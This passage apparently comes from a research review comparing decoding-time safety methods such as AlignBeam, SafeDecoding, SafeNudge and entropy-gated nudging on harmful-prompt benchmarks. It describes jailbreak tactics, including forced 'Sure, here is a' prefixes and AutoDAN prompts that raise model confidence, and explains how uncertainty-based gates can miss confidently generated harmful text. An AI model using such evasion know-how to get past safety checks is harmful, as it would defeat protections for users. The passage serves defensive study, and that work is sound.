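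| XSTest | 26.0 | +12.4 | +11.3 | +10.9 |

AlignBeam gained most on five of the six tests with harmful prompts, and proxy-tuning was one point ahead on the sixth. Its largest lead was on contextual HarmBench, which has only 62 prompts. AlignBeam improved the result on 16 of them overall, compared with three for proxy-tuning and seven for contrastive decoding. AlignBeam's lead of more than 10 points on Sorry-Bench is more convincing because that test has 440 prompts.

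Chawla and colleagues interpret the rise on XSTest as more over-refusal, by nearly the same amount for all three methods. The scoring makes this interpretation doubtful. Meta's aligned Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.4%, which is 200 out of 450. A model would get that score if the judge rated every answer safe and the scoring program gave credit only for the 200 harmful prompts. A higher score may therefore mean fewer unsafe answers, not more refusals.

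A second comparison, with untuned Qwen2.5 7B as the target, includes SafeDecoding. These are the percentages of standard HarmBench answers judged safe.

| Guide | Target alone | AlignBeam | Contrastive decoding | Proxy-tuning | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 47.3 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 88.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 47.3 | 80.2 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 59.3 |

AlignBeam had the largest advantage with the small guide. This is promising, but the result comes from the method's own developers. They also found that performance depends strongly on the choice of guide and prompt.

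### SafeNudge: acting when the text looks unsafe

SafeDecoding and AlignBeam steer the start of every answer, whether or not the request is harmful. SafeNudge, which Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) describe in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, steers only once the answer looks unsafe. As the target generates text, a small classifier uses the target's internal state to estimate the probability that the text is harmful. The classifier was right on 92% of new examples.

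If the estimate passes a threshold, the program inserts a hidden sentence into the answer, with an apology for being about to produce something unsafe and a promise of a safe version. The wording is fixed, and no guide model writes it. The program then repeats the last few visible tokens so that the target continues smoothly and the user doesn't notice a break. In one example, the target had begun to design a website promoting conspiracy theories, and after the hidden sentence it designed one that debunks them.

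Fonseca and colleagues tested SafeNudge on 260 harmful requests and forced each answer to begin with words such as "Sure, here is a". It reduced unsafe answers from 55.4% to 25.0% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only from 82.7% to 72.3% for an "uncensored" version of the same model. The hidden sentence seems to depend on safety training that the target already has, which makes it a poor substitute for an aligned guide.

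The average time per token rose by about a third on harmful requests. On Fonseca and colleagues' test of ordinary instructions, the target's score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The classifier flagged most harmful answers within the first 5 to 20 tokens, so the user may already see some unsafe text when the program acts.

### Can confidently harmful text get past an uncertainty gate?

Nudging uses the guide model only when the target model is uncertain about the next token, so it does not stop harmful text that the target generates confidently. How often this happens depends on how confident models are when generating harmful text.

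Several experiments suggest that language models are often uncertain when they respond to harmful prompts or jailbreaks. Besides Hu and colleagues' result with harmful prompts, *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher entropy at the first token when a prompt contains an attack. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), Shen, Zhao and colleagues tried 1,000 jailbreaks on four aligned models, and all four were less certain in harmful answers than in safe ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, average entropy was 1.16 in harmful answers and 0.48 in safe ones.

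These averages can include many tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. Shen and colleagues also attribute the uncertainty to a conflict between the attack and the model's safety training. Nudging is meant for untuned models, which have had no such training, so the result may not apply to them.

There are also clear exceptions. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, tried to detect jailbreaks from low confidence in the first token. This usually worked, but it failed badly on Vicuna 13B with AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts automatically. In about 95% of random pairs of one attack prompt and one harmless prompt, Vicuna was more confident after the attack. Llama models could be almost completely confident after both kinds of prompt.

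Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* that, for reasoning models, confidence is a better signal than uncertainty for when to intervene. They found that safety questions in a model's reasoning, such as whether a request breaks the rules, tended to appear after points of low entropy (high confidence). Their method, SafeRemind, adds a safety reminder when entropy is low at the end of a line of reasoning. On HarmBench, it raised the share of safe answers from a 7B DeepSeek reasoning model from 45.0% to 90.5%. This shows that intervening at confident points can work well, but not that it works better than intervening at uncertain ones.

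None of these experiments ran nudging on an untuned model under attack and recorded when the gate opened, so the claim that confident harmful answers are a serious practical problem for nudging is an inference. If the gate opens late, the guide might still not prevent a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues found that aligned models often continue a harmful answer once it has begun, and a small aligned guide could do the same. A direct test would record, for each harmful answer, whether the guide never acted or acted but failed to redirect it.
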